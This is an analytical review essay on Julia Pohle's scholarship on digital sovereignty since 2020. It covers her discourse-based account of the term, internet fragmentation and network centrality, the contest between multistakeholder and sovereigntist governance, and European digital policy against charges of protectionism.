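# Julia Pohle on digital sovereignty since 2020

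## The 2020 essay: what digital sovereignty is said to mean

Digital sovereignty is the claim that a state, an economy, a group or a person should be able to make its own decisions about digital technology. People disagree about what that requires. The governments of China, Russia, Germany and France all use the term, as do software companies and activists, often for plans that have little in common. In Europe it was once a specialist term. The Atlantic Council's *Digital sovereignty* (2026) describes the idea as now mainstream, with Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, among the leaders who call for it.

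Julia Pohle is deputy director of the Centre Marc Bloch in Berlin and leads a project at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, according to re:publica's speaker page *Julia Pohle* (2026). She also advises the German government and the European Commission on digital policy. In December 2020, she and Thorsten Thiel, then at Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, published *Digital sovereignty* (2020), an essay that a lot of later work builds on. They wanted to know how an idea that the internet had supposedly made obsolete became so popular, and what people are doing when they invoke it.

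### Sovereignty before and after the internet

The sixteenth-century philosopher Jean Bodin defined sovereignty as the ruler's authority to make final decisions. Jean-Jacques Rousseau later assigned that authority to the people. Pohle and Thiel work with three meanings that grew out of this history: external sovereignty, a state's independence from other states; internal sovereignty, its supreme power over everyone within its territory; and popular sovereignty, the right of citizens to govern themselves. A state can have full external and internal sovereignty while denying its citizens popular sovereignty, which matters for the essay's ending.

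All of these meanings presuppose a territory, and in the 1990s many people thought that territory would soon stop mattering. Cyber exceptionalism is the belief that the internet is a separate kind of space in which state authority does not or should not apply. Its best-known text is John Perry Barlow's 1996 declaration of the independence of cyberspace, and its politics were usually libertarian. Pohle and Thiel identify several arguments behind it: a global network crosses too many jurisdictions for any national one to deal with it properly, legislatures work more slowly than software firms, and people online can dodge liability because it is hard to establish who did what. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's overview *Digital Sovereignty* (2026), some believers went further and held that cyberspace needed its own sovereignty, much like a separate nation state.

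States did not fade away as predicted. Pohle and Thiel point out that the internet never developed outside the law, and that it depended on public research infrastructure as well as on markets. Commerce then changed the network, as companies built walled gardens (closed services whose owners decide what gets in) and wanted to know who their users were. This made digital traffic easier to observe and steer, including for governments.

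Multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, engineers and civil society jointly make rules for the internet, posed a milder challenge. From about 2000, its supporters offered it as a way to do without a central authority. States take part but have no final say, and some governments objected, wanting intergovernmental bodies to make the binding decisions. The model also suffered from too many parallel processes and an agenda that drifted from technical matters to openly political ones. Pohle and Thiel conclude that it survives as a parallel arrangement for non-binding coordination. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, states increasingly regulate applications and content, while non-governmental organisations still look after the underlying standards and protocols.

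By 2020, few people still argued that networks themselves would dissolve the state. Large platform companies were a more plausible rival to it. They own infrastructure on which whole societies rely, set the rules of markets and structure public debate, and traditional political mechanisms barely reach them. Pohle and Thiel say one can describe many of them as quasi-sovereign. They also find it slightly paradoxical that governments responded to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of mass surveillance by demanding national control of their own, without questioning such concentrations of power.

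### Whose self-determination?

Pohle and Thiel sort the resulting claims by whose capacity to decide the speaker wants to strengthen: the state's, the economy's or the individual's.

Claims on behalf of the state are the most prominent. China made them first, under names such as "cyber sovereignty", because it saw networked communication as a threat to its political system. Russia and other authoritarian or semi-authoritarian countries adapted the idea. Western governments came to it through security concerns, as computer security became a matter of national security and then spread to ever more areas. The measures include data localisation, a requirement that companies store or process data within a given territory, and Schengen routing, Deutsche Telekom's unsuccessful proposal to keep European traffic on European routes. Governments usually justify such steps as protection from foreign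 intelligence services and companies. Pohle and Thiel report a widespread suspicion that governments also have motives they rarely state, since data kept at home are easier for a country's own police and spies to reach and bring revenue to local internet providers. They also report that academics and engineers fear national measures will break up the global internet and isolate the countries that adopt them.

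Economic arguments for digital sovereignty concern dependence on foreign suppliers, above all American and increasingly Chinese ones. Governments treat digital sovereignty as part of industrial policy. They support domestic innovation and local competitors, write rules for digital trade, and sponsor projects such as the European cloud initiative Gaia-X. Politicians and scholars in India and other emerging economies make the case more sharply, speaking of digital colonialism, while officials and businesses in some Western countries have been quick to respond with accusations of protectionism. Pohle and Thiel observe that authoritarian and democratic governments both pursue economic independence, though democracies sometimes add that domestic services will respect users' rights. Pohle and Thiel are only mildly cautious here, mostly reporting early criticism of Gaia-X as over-ambitious and state-driven.

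Claims to digital sovereignty for individuals are newer and come mainly from democracies, especially Germany. Policymakers and civil society groups there speak of "user sovereignty" or "digital consumer sovereignty", meaning a person's ability to act and decide online consciously, deliberately and independently. They propose encryption, data protection, more transparent business models and incentives for user-friendly domestic technology. Most measures, however, aim at digital literacy. The German research ministry, for example, set up a fund on the view that literacy includes a critical attitude to technology and one's own data as well as skill with the tools.

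Tech activists use nearly the same words to mean something else. They want people to understand the power that companies and states hold over them, and to take back their technology and data, for instance through free software. Pohle and Thiel accept that some of the activists' measures overlap with official ones, but insist that the underlying beliefs differ.

Pohle and Thiel warn that policymakers who promise user sovereignty often reduce citizens to consumers of digital services. For example, a course on privacy settings helps people as consumers but gives them no say, as citizens, over whether a ministry may demand their data. Talk of consumer autonomy can then obscure measures that mainly serve security or business and end up restricting privacy or free expression.

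The sorting works well for most government programmes. It is less comfortable with groups. Indigenous nations, autonomous regions and activist collectives are neither states in the ordinary sense nor individuals, and the essay's scheme gives them no category of their own. Pohle's later work gives them more room. The summary of a project for which she is the German applicant, the DFG's *(Re-)claiming digital sovereignty in discourse, policy and practice*, names exactly these "quasi-state" claimants alongside states. (The DFG is Germany's main research funder.)

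### What the word does

Sovereignty in the traditional sense rests on enforceable law and ultimately on the state's monopoly on violence. People who call for digital sovereignty can seldom point to such a basis. Pohle and Thiel find that these calls are mostly aspirations or recommendations for action. They therefore treat the term as a discursive practice, a way of using language that has political effects, such as justifying a measure or uniting allies, whatever the term's legal content. Their opening example is the German government's promise, in its programme for the 2020 EU presidency, to make digital sovereignty a "leitmotiv of European digital policy". A leitmotiv creates no rights or duties, but it puts the state and the home economy back at the centre of the subject and makes a mixed collection of measures look like parts of one plan.

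The vagueness of "digital sovereignty" makes the term politically useful. Lambach and Oppermann, who studied it in German political debate, call this "interpretive flexibility". Pohle takes up their point in her essay *The European Strive for Digital Sovereignty* (2023), where she writes that politicians of every party can project their own priorities onto the idea because it is fuzzy. The Weizenbaum Institute calls such an expression a political high-value word. No one can oppose it, and those who adopt it make no promise that can be checked, but with enough overuse it may come to mean nothing.

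In *Sending Signals or Building Bridges?*, Georg Wenzelburger and Pascal König (2025) compare two explanations for why EU politicians talk about digital sovereignty. Politicians might use the term to signal to foreign companies and governments that Europe will set its own rules. If so, it should be prominent in public speeches and appear close to talk of promoting European values. Alternatively, the term might help politicians agree among themselves. In that case, speakers should mostly press their own concrete concerns, and the term should not be associated with any particular party.

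Wenzelburger and König studied 1,033 sentences from 13 speeches that senior EU officials gave between July 2020 and February 2022, and 3,425 sentences from six European Parliament debates on digital strategies and laws. They and their assistants coded the sentences under ten headings, such as economic benefits, consumer protection and data protection, and kept one heading for explicit mentions of digital or technological sovereignty.

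Explicit mentions of sovereignty were rare. The parliamentary debates contained 125, or fewer than four per hundred sentences. Officials mentioned sovereignty in about 4 percent of their sentences and economic benefits in 14 percent. Individual officials varied widely. Thierry Breton, then commissioner for the internal market, and Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, both reached 13 percent, while von der Leyen's share rounds to zero. Members of Parliament focused on the priorities of their parties and committees, with conservatives stressing economic benefits and the left stressing data protection.

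Wenzelburger and König then ran a correspondence analysis, which turns a table of counts into a map. Groups that talk alike lie close together, and a topic that all groups raise about equally lies near the middle. The main axis accounted for almost 60 percent of the variation and ran from economic development to personal rights. Digital sovereignty lay near the centre. They conclude that the term serves mainly as a common denominator inside the EU and only secondarily as a signal to outsiders.

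That fits Pohle and Thiel's account but supports it less than it seems to. The term's place near the middle of the map suggests that no party owned it, but it doesn't show that the term led anyone to agree, and a term this rare cannot have shaped much of the negotiation by itself. The coding also partly explains the result, since Wenzelburger and König count arguments about sustainability or data protection as aspects of digital sovereignty whether or not the speaker mentions sovereignty. Their headings don't show whether a speaker supported the laws. The Greens and the right-wing populist Identity and Democracy group both talked a lot about liberal rights, but the Greens often praised the new laws for protecting those rights, while the populists complained that the laws endangered free speech.

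Wenzelburger and König concede several limits. National governments, especially eurosceptic ones, may understand the term differently. Counting sentences gives a landmark speech no extra weight, and the Commission's key strategy documents stress sovereignty far more than its speeches do. The material is also ageing, since it ends in spring 2022. Von der Leyen hardly used the word in the sample but now appears in the Atlantic Council report as one of the term's champions.

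Pohle and Thiel conclude that when everyone can endorse a term, it is easy to overlook who gains power from the measures it justifies. Many democratic governments suggest that they can tame the large platforms by bringing them under democratic sovereignty. Pohle and Thiel think that is not enough, because strengthening digital sovereignty often means building infrastructures of control, and possibly of manipulation, and somebody has to control those who run them. They also object to the European habit of equating digital sovereignty with the defence of liberal and democratic values. "Digital sovereignty is not an end in itself", they write, and they ask for procedures that open sovereign power to public reflection and control. In the older vocabulary, they hold internal and external sovereignty to the standard of popular sovereignty. They do not say what the procedures would be. This is the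 least developed part of the essay, since a reader who accepts the demand still has no test for telling an accountable digital policy from an unaccountable one.

### From the word to the things

*Digital sovereignty – Rhetoric and reality* (Falkner, Heidebrecht and colleagues, 2024) examines whether policy has changed along with the talk of digital sovereignty in nine major areas of EU digital policymaking, drawing on a special issue of the *Journal of European Public Policy*. The contributors found a move towards more control of the digital in all nine areas, but sovereignty language accompanied it only in some. Falkner and colleagues attribute this gap to politicians weighing the advantages and disadvantages of using such language in a given venue, policy area or country.

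This shows that talk of digital sovereignty is not a substitute for action. But the EU has evidently extended its control in areas where few people called it sovereignty, which is a problem for anyone who studies only the talk. Pohle and Thiel's analysis can explain what the word achieves where politicians use it, but it can't show where power has shifted.

In *Reassessing "infrastructuring digital sovereignty"* (2025), Francesca Musiani of the French research organisation CNRS proposes to study digital sovereignty as practices embedded in infrastructure, by looking at who builds and maintains a system and what they fight about. One of her cases is DNS4EU, a European service that translates internet names into the numerical addresses computers use. Its backers claim better cybersecurity and smoother enforcement of content rules, while its critics say it could concentrate too many core functions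 of the internet in one place. One could learn from speeches that Europe wants such a service, but the dispute over concentration is about how it is built.

Democratic and authoritarian versions of digital sovereignty are also harder to tell apart when one looks at the equipment involved. European public administrations use the open-source social network Mastodon, Russia has a national operating system, Astra Linux, and China is moving from Microsoft to Kylin Linux. All three use open-source software to depend less on American suppliers. Musiani also notes that democratic governments have taken an interest in intrusive tools such as facial recognition, while Western companies have helped authoritarian states build their systems.

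Musiani's approach fills a gap in the 2020 essay more than it contradicts it. Pohle and Thiel mention infrastructures of control, but they write mostly about claims and justifications. The two lines of work have since joined in ClaimSov, a project that Musiani describes and for which Pohle is the German applicant. It is planned for 2025 to 2028 and will compare discourse, policy and practice in the EU, France and Germany, in the United States and Canada, and in Russia and China.

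Daniel Mügge is more skeptical of the concept. In *Making digital sovereignty tractable* (2026), a short piece from November, he argues that any attempt to define or measure digital sovereignty in general is "doomed to fail". He thinks the term is a useful catchphrase for many separate vulnerabilities, but he would rather remove what he calls "digital unsovereignties" one at a time. To do this, he uses a matrix. Along one side he lists typical dangers: someone switches off critical infrastructure, abuses data, siphons off profits or locks users into a product, or the available technology does not suit local values. Along the other he lists areas of life where technology is critical, such as education, healthcare, news, payments and navigation. He then marks the combinations that matter most, such as disruption for payments and perhaps the abuse of data for healthcare.

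This makes the questions answerable. One can find out who dominates the storage of health data in Belgium, or which companies reach children through the software in Irish high schools, and then compare countries. Mügge admits that this approach does not suit some dependencies. Nearly everyone carries a phone that runs Apple's or Google's system, and a problem that large still needs general rules such as the EU's Digital Markets Act.

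Mügge and Pohle hold similar views of the term itself, since neither treats it as a concept with a fixed content, but they differ on what to do next. Mügge would set the definition aside and act on priorities that follow "what matters to people". Somebody has to decide what those priorities are, though, and a finance ministry, a hospital and a privacy group would shade different squares of his matrix. Pohle and Thiel wrote six years before the matrix and don't discuss such tools, but their closing demand applies directly to it. Citizens would need a way to contest both the ranking and the powers that a government takes on to fix the highest-ranked squares.

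## Internet fragmentation and the contest over who governs the internet, 2022 to 2024

In their 2020 essay, Pohle and Thiel left open whether national measures would break up the global internet. Pohle took up that question in two 2022 articles with Daniel Voelsen, a political scientist then at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs. Internet fragmentation is the splitting of the global internet into parts that no longer fully connect or that follow incompatible rules. Pohle and Voelsen argue that states and companies are rearranging power over the internet, but that this does not yet amount to fragmentation.

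### Power as position in a network

In *Centrality and power*, Pohle and Voelsen (2022) use network theory to examine the conflict between centralisation and decentralisation of the internet's technical foundations and governance. They see this conflict as underlying the more familiar one, in which liberal governments defend an open internet against authoritarian governments that want to bring it under the Westphalian order, where each state is supreme on its own territory. They agree that the familiar conflict also matters.

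Network theory describes a system as nodes and the links between them, and a node can owe its power to its position. A small exchange that all traffic has to cross can monitor, slow or block it, which gives the exchange more of this kind of power than a much larger network that others can easily bypass. Pohle and Voelsen apply the idea to the internet as a technical, social and economic network, and to its governance.

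Their German companion article, *Das Netz und die Netze* (2022), treats the same subject historically. In *Soziologie der Deglobalisierung* (2022), his editorial for the journal issue, Schmalz summarises the article's account in three phases. Until the 1990s, pioneers built an open network under American leadership. In the 2000s, the network spread around the world and more actors gained influence over it. Most recently, governments have regulated their parts of it more heavily, in China and Russia but also in democracies, while private companies have monopolised other parts.

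States and companies thus both try to consolidate their power over sub-networks, such as all the providers in a country or everything that happens inside one platform. Pohle and Voelsen conclude that power is spreading among more actors while new points of central control appear. These two trends can coexist at different scales. No single actor dominates the whole internet as the United States once did, but a state or company may be tightening its control within a given sub-network.

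An invented example, which is not Pohle and Voelsen's, illustrates the mechanism. A, B and C are internet providers in one country, X is an exchange in that country where networks hand traffic to each other, and F and G are foreign networks. Six links join them: A–X, B–X, A–F, C–F, B–G and F–G. The five networks other than X form ten pairs. If traffic takes the route with the fewest links, only A and B communicate through X. Four pairs communicate through F, including two pairs of domestic providers, A–C and B–C, whose traffic leaves the country and comes back.

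Now the government orders domestic providers to send everything through X. The providers drop their foreign links, C connects to X, and X connects to F and G. The network still has six links and every node can still reach every other, but nine of the ten pairs now depend on X. Under a milder rule covering only traffic between domestic providers, C would add a link to X and the providers would keep their foreign links.

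| Rule | Pairs whose traffic crosses X | Pairs whose traffic crosses F | Pairs that lose contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 |
| Domestic traffic must cross X | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 |
| All traffic of domestic providers must cross X | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

A node's betweenness centrality is the share of shortest routes that cross it. Under the strict rule, this share rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for X. A test only of whether the nodes can still connect would show no change, but whoever runs X can now inspect or stop nearly all traffic.

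The milder rule resembles Schengen routing, Deutsche Telekom's failed plan for European traffic. In the example, such a rule ends the detours through F, providing the protection from foreign surveillance that its supporters wanted. It also triples the number of pairs that depend on the domestic exchange, which lends some support to the suspicion that governments want such schemes partly for their own surveillance. The rule does not protect traffic whose destination is abroad, so a German customer of an American email service would have gained little from Schengen routing.

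Schengen routing also shows that the contest between liberal and authoritarian states is only part of the explanation, since a company in a democracy proposed moving control over traffic to domestic territory on privacy grounds. But regime type still matters. Keremoğlu, Weidmann and colleagues (2024), in *Network topology facilitates internet traffic control in autocracies*, compared network layouts under different political systems and found that the layout in autocracies makes it easier for governments to control traffic. Pohle and Voelsen write in the German article that the struggle over sub-networks strengthens authoritarian ideas of order. Courts in different countries can also differ greatly in what they let governments do with an internet exchange, even when the exchanges occupy the same position in the network.

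### Which kind of fragmentation?

Pohle (2023) returned to the subject in a short essay, *Vom Mythos der Zersplitterung* ("On the Myth of Splintering"), which questions whether the global network is really breaking into incompatible parts. Whether she is right depends on what counts as fragmentation, because technical, governmental and commercial fragmentation have different causes.

Technical fragmentation occurs when networks stop sharing the protocols and identifiers that let them find and communicate with each other. Division alone is not enough, because the internet has always consisted of thousands of autonomous but compatible systems, as the report *'Splinternets'* points out. A state could cause a technical split by requiring its own incompatible protocols or setting up a separate root for the domain name system, so that the same address led to different places in different countries.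 Few sovereignty measures go that far, and even the European service DNS4EU relies on the common root. Mitchell (2023), in *Is the Internet Fragmenting or Just Evolving?*, reports that many engineers, including his colleagues at the Internet Society, have tried to calm fears of a split by pointing out how hard it is to develop separate protocols.

Sovereignty measures most directly cause governmental fragmentation. Filtering, data localisation and conflicting legal duties can make a service available in one country and not in another, even though all the cables and protocols still work. Commercial fragmentation comes mostly from companies closing their services to each other's users. Sovereignty measures can add to it when a company withholds a product from a country instead of adapting it to local rules. They can also reduce it, as with the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest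 messaging services to open up to smaller rivals.

Some of the disagreement is therefore about words. Lambach (2019), in *The internet is already fragmented*, found the internet much more fragmented than people thought, but still holding together. Komaitis (2026), in *Internet Protocols, Power and the Rebirth of the Border*, writes that states are fragmenting the internet, but he calls it technically interoperable and describes the result as "incremental reconfiguration". That is close to the reading Pohle and Voelsen prefer. Their argument is most convincing about technical fragmentation. It is less reassuring to someone whose government blocks half the sites she wants to read, because for her the internet has split even if the protocols still work across borders.

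### Mueller's case against sovereignty

Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology thinks sovereignty is the wrong principle for cyberspace, even when democracies claim it. In *Sovereignty and Cyberspace* (2018), he argued that the internet's protocols create a global commons and a virtual space without territory. He restated the case in the Internet Governance Project's *The debate on sovereignty in cyberspace* (2024), where he compares cyberspace to the high seas. He adds that the internet has developed its own regulatory institutions, which work across borders and respond to businesses and civil society better than governments could.

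The internet can belong to no state even though every cable and server lies on some state's territory, just as the ocean between ports belongs to no one even though the ports lie on territory. Mueller (2020) put his strongest argument to a conference on cyber norms in *Hague keynote sovereignty in cyberspace*. He argued that sovereignty means having the final say, and two states cannot both have the final say over one shared system. If they compete for it, they will push the internet towards either "national digital islands" or a single global sovereign that disempowers other states and most users. A democracy that claims final authority over its part of the network, even with good intentions, sets off the same competition as an autocracy. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty*, argues that international law now lacks safeguards to stop states from using their sovereignty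 to splinter the internet into national networks.

In *The European Strive for Digital Sovereignty*, Pohle writes that a few platforms, most of them American or Chinese, gained so much control over data flows that the open protocols became almost worthless. She also argues that the ideal of a free and open internet always served American interests, because it helped persuade other countries to open their markets to American hardware, software and content. If she is right, keeping other governments out would not leave the network to its users. Komaitis makes the related argument that early internet governance seemed to have no sovereign because the United States had the power to intervene but seldom used it.

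Pohle and Voelsen's findings also suggest a middle course between isolated networks and an internet controlled by a single global power. Sub-networks can have stricter rules and still connect to the rest of the internet. Pohle has since proposed different rules for different layers of the internet, which might help sub-networks stay connected while keeping their own rules.

Mueller could accept much of this. Governments can use competition law against a dominant platform without claiming sovereignty over cyberspace, and the protocols remain open to anyone who wants to build a rival. He could also say that regulated sub-networks are only a stage on the way to islands, and Krishnamurthy's point about missing safeguards would support him. Pohle's answer is stronger against Mueller's account of the present than against his prediction. She also calls a global vision built on sovereignty "just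 as aspirational" as the liberal ideal it would replace, because people associate the word with control more than with rights.

### How the multistakeholder view became dominant

The institutions that Mueller trusts mostly follow the multistakeholder model. In *From multistakeholderism to digital sovereignty*, Pohle and Santaniello (2024) ask whether sovereignty is displacing this model as the normal way to think about internet governance. They study the struggle between what the political scientist Maarten Hajer calls discourse coalitions.

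A discourse coalition is a set of actors who share storylines. A storyline is a short account of an issue, for example of what the problem is, who caused it and who should solve it. Members can have different interests and beliefs, and they need not coordinate or even recognise each other as allies. *Discourse Coalitions in Internet Governance*, by Santaniello and Palladino, explains Hajer's two signs that a discourse has become dominant. People come to understand the subject through its categories, and they build organisations and routines around those categories.

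Santaniello and Palladino use this framework to trace the rise of the multistakeholder view. In the 1990s, the US government and technology companies fought over domain names with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and the governments that backed it. The American side argued that the internet was a technical matter that slow, bureaucratic states would only disrupt. It won, and a private non-profit, ICANN, took over the domain name system under American oversight.

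The dispute resumed at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Brazil, Russia, India, China and many developing countries rejected American oversight and wanted governments to make binding decisions together. Civil society groups wanted limits on both states and corporations. The tension endangered the summit until the participants agreed on multistakeholder governance. The final texts gave each group a part according to its "role and responsibilities" but left those largely undefined. Governments received a special role in international public policy, but not in day-to-day technical matters. The new Internet Governance Forum could discuss and advise but not make binding decisions. The documents included many of the claims made by countries demanding more state authority, but ICANN continued to operate much as before.

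Multistakeholder governance therefore owed some of its success to the kind of vagueness that Pohle and Thiel found in digital sovereignty. Governments could all support multistakeholder governance while still disagreeing about what it meant and who should be in charge.

Santaniello and Palladino analysed 78 written contributions to the ten-year review in 2015. They place the EU and the United States in a "neoliberal" coalition, which blamed regulation and protectionism for holding back the internet, and China and Russia in a "sovereigntist" one. Early drafts of the outcome mentioned territorial integrity and non-interference. The final resolution left out both but gave governments the leading role in cybersecurity. Santaniello and Palladino argue that this was not a concession to China and Russia, because the United States, too, had always claimed sovereignty over security.

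### Democracies adopt the other side's language

Sovereignty thus figured in democracies' thinking before they used the word much. Pohle, Riccardo Nanni and Santaniello, introducing the special issue *Unthinking Digital Sovereignty* (2025), identify 2016 as the year when the term's growing popularity became especially clear. That year, the EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which applied to companies outside its territory, China passed its Cybersecurity Law, and Americans elected Donald Trump on a protectionist programme. Western democracies have since placed more emphasis on internal and democratic sovereignty, which they present as a condition for citizens to shape digital change themselves. Komaitis offers a simpler motive, which is that allies of the United States want to protect themselves against what it could do with its control of infrastructure, whether or not it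 has done anything yet.

None of this required democracies to renounce the multistakeholder model. *Having Your Digital Cake and Eating It* (Lucenti 2026) compares two narratives that the EU used between 2019 and 2024. One was about connectivity, collaboration and market inclusion, and the other was about domestic industry and less reliance on foreign powers. The concept of a discourse coalition allows for this, because actors belong to a coalition through the storylines they use, and one actor can use several. The concept is less useful for predicting which storyline the Commission will follow when openness and domestic control require opposite decisions.

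Pohle and Santaniello find that the pursuit of digital sovereignty increasingly challenges the dominance of the multistakeholder discourse. They leave open whether a new order will arrive, saying it depends on conditions that could support or weaken it. Hajer's two signs suggest that sovereignty would gain ground if international bodies wrote it into their mandates and procedures, and if governments that dislike each other could agree on a minimal version of it. It would lose ground if its democratic and authoritarian meanings drifted too far apart, or if governments found they still needed the existing technical bodies to keep their networks connected.

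The UN's twenty-year review of the summit, WSIS+20, concluded in December 2025 and provides a first test. The law professor Joanna Kulesza writes in CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* (2026) that the review reaffirmed the language of multistakeholder governance and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. By Hajer's criteria, the multistakeholder discourse has kept its position in the WSIS process and is more firmly institutionalised than before.

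Kulesza nonetheless thinks that power has moved elsewhere. Governments increasingly make rules for the internet through security legislation, trade agreements and criminal law, where the forum has little influence. The new UN Cybercrime Convention is better evidence of this shift than the forum's lack of binding decisions, since the forum could never issue them. The convention's provisions on jurisdiction and access to data affect the registries and infrastructure operators whose duties technical bodies also debate. Kulesza observes that lawyers discuss offences and evidence while the technical forums discuss abuse prevention and contracts, often in relation to the same conduct but with little reference to each other. An analysis of the WSIS texts alone would miss this shift, because governments can keep endorsing the multistakeholder model there while settling more questions elsewhere.

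## Europe's motives and the charge of protectionism, 2023 to 2025

In *The European Strive for Digital Sovereignty*, her essay of November 2023, Pohle argues that Europeans want digital sovereignty because they lost faith in an older idea of the internet. In trade negotiations, where governments now settle some of the rules for the internet, American officials often accuse Europe of digital protectionism, meaning barriers to digital trade that favour domestic firms. Pohle rejects protectionism as the explanation, and also the view that Europe is drifting towards authoritarian control of its networks.

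### What Europeans stopped believing

The older idea is the "free and open internet", a virtual space open to anyone and free from interference by outside powers. It grew out of cyber exceptionalism but reached far more people, because users and politicians could associate it with familiar values, such as free speech and later human rights in general. Technical bodies adopted it as a guiding principle, civil society groups invoked it to fight censorship, and most EU states joined the American campaign for internet freedom.

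Pohle argues that this ideal helped the United States in more ways than by opening foreign markets to its products. Washington also saw the internet as a tool for transforming authoritarian states, and people who accepted the ideal tended to accept the United States as the network's selfless guardian. Europeans who lost trust in the United States therefore had reason to doubt the ideal too. She traces this loss of trust to three dependencies that became visible over about a decade.

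One motive is dependence on infrastructure and data flows that others control. In the summer of 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed that American intelligence services and their allies were monitoring online communication on a massive scale. The leaks showed that the internet had central points of control and that these services were using them, although cyber exceptionalists had supposed that a decentralised network had none. The Brexit referendum of 2016 and the Brazilian elections of 2018 then made people aware that campaigners could use data flows to target small groups of voters and spread disinformation.

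Frances Burwell and Kenneth Propp describe some of the consequences in the Atlantic Council's *The European Union and the Search for Digital Sovereignty* (2020). In 2014, the German government cancelled the American company Verizon's contract to supply telecommunications to several federal agencies because it feared US intelligence could demand the data. In 2015, the European Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, a framework for sending personal data to the United States, after a challenge by the Austrian activist Max Schrems.

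Pohle also counts the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) among the repercussions of this period, but the Commission had proposed it in January 2012, more than a year before the Snowden leaks. The leaks may have helped it pass and made it stricter, but they can't have prompted the proposal.

Europeans also depend on private companies, most of them based outside Europe, for almost all their digital technology. The internet became commercial in several waves, first through e-commerce and the sale of access, and later through advertising based on personal data. Network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it, helped a few platforms pull ahead, and European policymakers found they had few ways to restrain them. Pohle sees the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how platforms handle illegal content and other risks, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts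 the largest platforms, as responses to this problem. The EU relies on other countries for over 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to a European Parliament estimate cited in the Atlantic Council's 2026 report, also by Burwell and Propp.

The broadest dependency is geopolitical and economic, and it includes the other two. According to Pohle, the Covid-19 pandemic made it clearer than ever that the supply chains behind digital technology build on old inequalities and create new ones, although early enthusiasts had expected the internet to even out differences between rich and poor countries. China's Digital Silk Road infrastructure projects abroad and its rivalry with the United States then persuaded European policymakers that this dependency was a problem for Europe as well as for developing countries. The Commission responded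 with a "European third way" between the American and Chinese models.

Pohle reads all this as the first stage of a search for a new vision of digital interconnection, although European policymakers don't yet describe it that way. She considers the new vision more realistic about the role of states but doubts that it can replace the old one. The European version includes human rights and democratic values, but the number of liberal democracies is shrinking, and the word "sovereignty" still suggests control.

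### The case against Europe

In 2020, Burwell and Propp framed the test for protectionism as whether European rules would favour European companies over foreign ones. They had some reason to worry. Thierry Breton, who was about to become the EU's internal market commissioner, told Parliament that technological sovereignty was not a protectionist concept, but on another occasion he said he wanted to see that "European data will be used for European companies in priority".

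France's digital services tax, which took effect in January 2020, is a good example of what critics have in mind. It takes three percent of the revenue of platforms that sell advertising or user data or act as intermediaries for services, but only if they earn more than €750 million from such business worldwide and €25 million in France. Few European companies are that large. The US Trade Representative found the tax discriminatory, and the White House considered tariffs on up to $2.4 billion of French goods before the two presidents agreed on a pause.

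The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, adds that such taxes fall on revenue, so companies pay even when they are losing money. A platform with €100 million in revenue in France and €99 million in costs, for example, would owe €3 million in tax, which would turn its €1 million profit into a €2 million loss.

The charge has become harsher since then. According to ITIF's *Defending American Tech in Global Markets* (2025), the EU fined American technology companies $6.7 billion in 2024. Five of the seven "gatekeepers" that must follow the DMA are American. Some European politicians have been open about their aims. Andreas Schwab, a member of the European Parliament, said he wanted to counter the dominance of US firms. In August 2025, Donald Trump wrote that digital taxes and regulations "are all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American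 Technology". In December, his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, accused the EU of harassing American service providers and suggested that the United States would retaliate.

In *'European Digital Sovereignty'*, the French law professor Theodore Christakis (2020) accepts that Europeans have legitimate fears about foreign snooping, but warns that governments can misuse data protection to help domestic businesses. He asks what data localisation would cost European companies, whether it would make data any safer, and what other countries would conclude if Europe adopted a measure that Russia had promoted early on. He thinks Europe, after years of criticising Chinese protectionism, would contradict itself if it copied Chinese policies on the grounds that China gets away with them.

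The strongest version of the charge doesn't depend on bad faith. Europe may sincerely fear dependence and still adopt rules that take money from foreign competitors, leave its own businesses with worse or more expensive services, and give authoritarian governments an excuse. ITIF even argues that local storage requirements fail as protectionism in countries without a competitive cloud industry, because they only force American companies to build expensive data centres.

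Pohle cites Burwell and Propp, along with Christakis, for the view that Europe's efforts are digital protectionism, but all three are more cautious. Burwell and Propp asked whether Europe might stray into protectionism and expected the new rules to be less harmful than some feared. Google, which had an obvious interest in the subject, supported their 2020 brief for the Atlantic Council, although the council states that donors do not determine its conclusions. Christakis wanted Europe to separate justified restrictions from unjustified ones.

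### What counts as protectionism

Governments accuse each other of digital protectionism without agreeing on what the term means. Aaronson (2018), in *What Are We Talking about When We Talk about Digital Protectionism?*, found that the United States, the EU and Canada had all called other countries' policies protectionist, sometimes hypocritically. In a presentation to the US International Trade Commission, Aaronson reported that only the United States had an official definition, and that it kept changing.

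In 2013, the US Trade Representative complained that privacy laws in British Columbia and Nova Scotia discriminated against American suppliers by requiring that personal information stay in Canada. Canada later accepted limits on data localisation in its trade agreement with the United States and Mexico. Yet the Council on Foreign Relations' *Digital Protectionism?* points out that the United States also argued that China held back e-commerce by failing to enforce its privacy laws.

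The EU instead distinguishes between personal and non-personal data. Since 2018 it has barred member states from requiring that non-personal data be kept on their territory, except for reasons of public security. It requires European privacy protection to still apply when personal data goes abroad, and it treats that protection as a fundamental right. Japan wanted rules on data flows in its 2019 trade agreement with the EU but got only a promise to return to the subject. *The Rise of Digital Protectionism?*, a paper on the EU and the United States, uses a much broader definition and counts the GDPR, the DMA and the DSA among the common forms of digital protectionism. Under a definition that broad, almost any demanding rule qualifies, so calling a law protectionist is not by itself a reason to oppose it.

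### Do motives answer a charge about effects?

Pohle's account answers the charge of protectionism only in part, but it is a good reply to people who think Europe invented its worries to shelter its industry. The dispute over Huawei supports her, though she doesn't use it. Washington pressed European governments to keep the Chinese company out of their 5G mobile networks, which gave them a strong pretext for protecting Ericsson and Nokia, the European firms with most to gain. Yet several governments hesitated, mainly because other suppliers cost more, as Burwell and Propp report.

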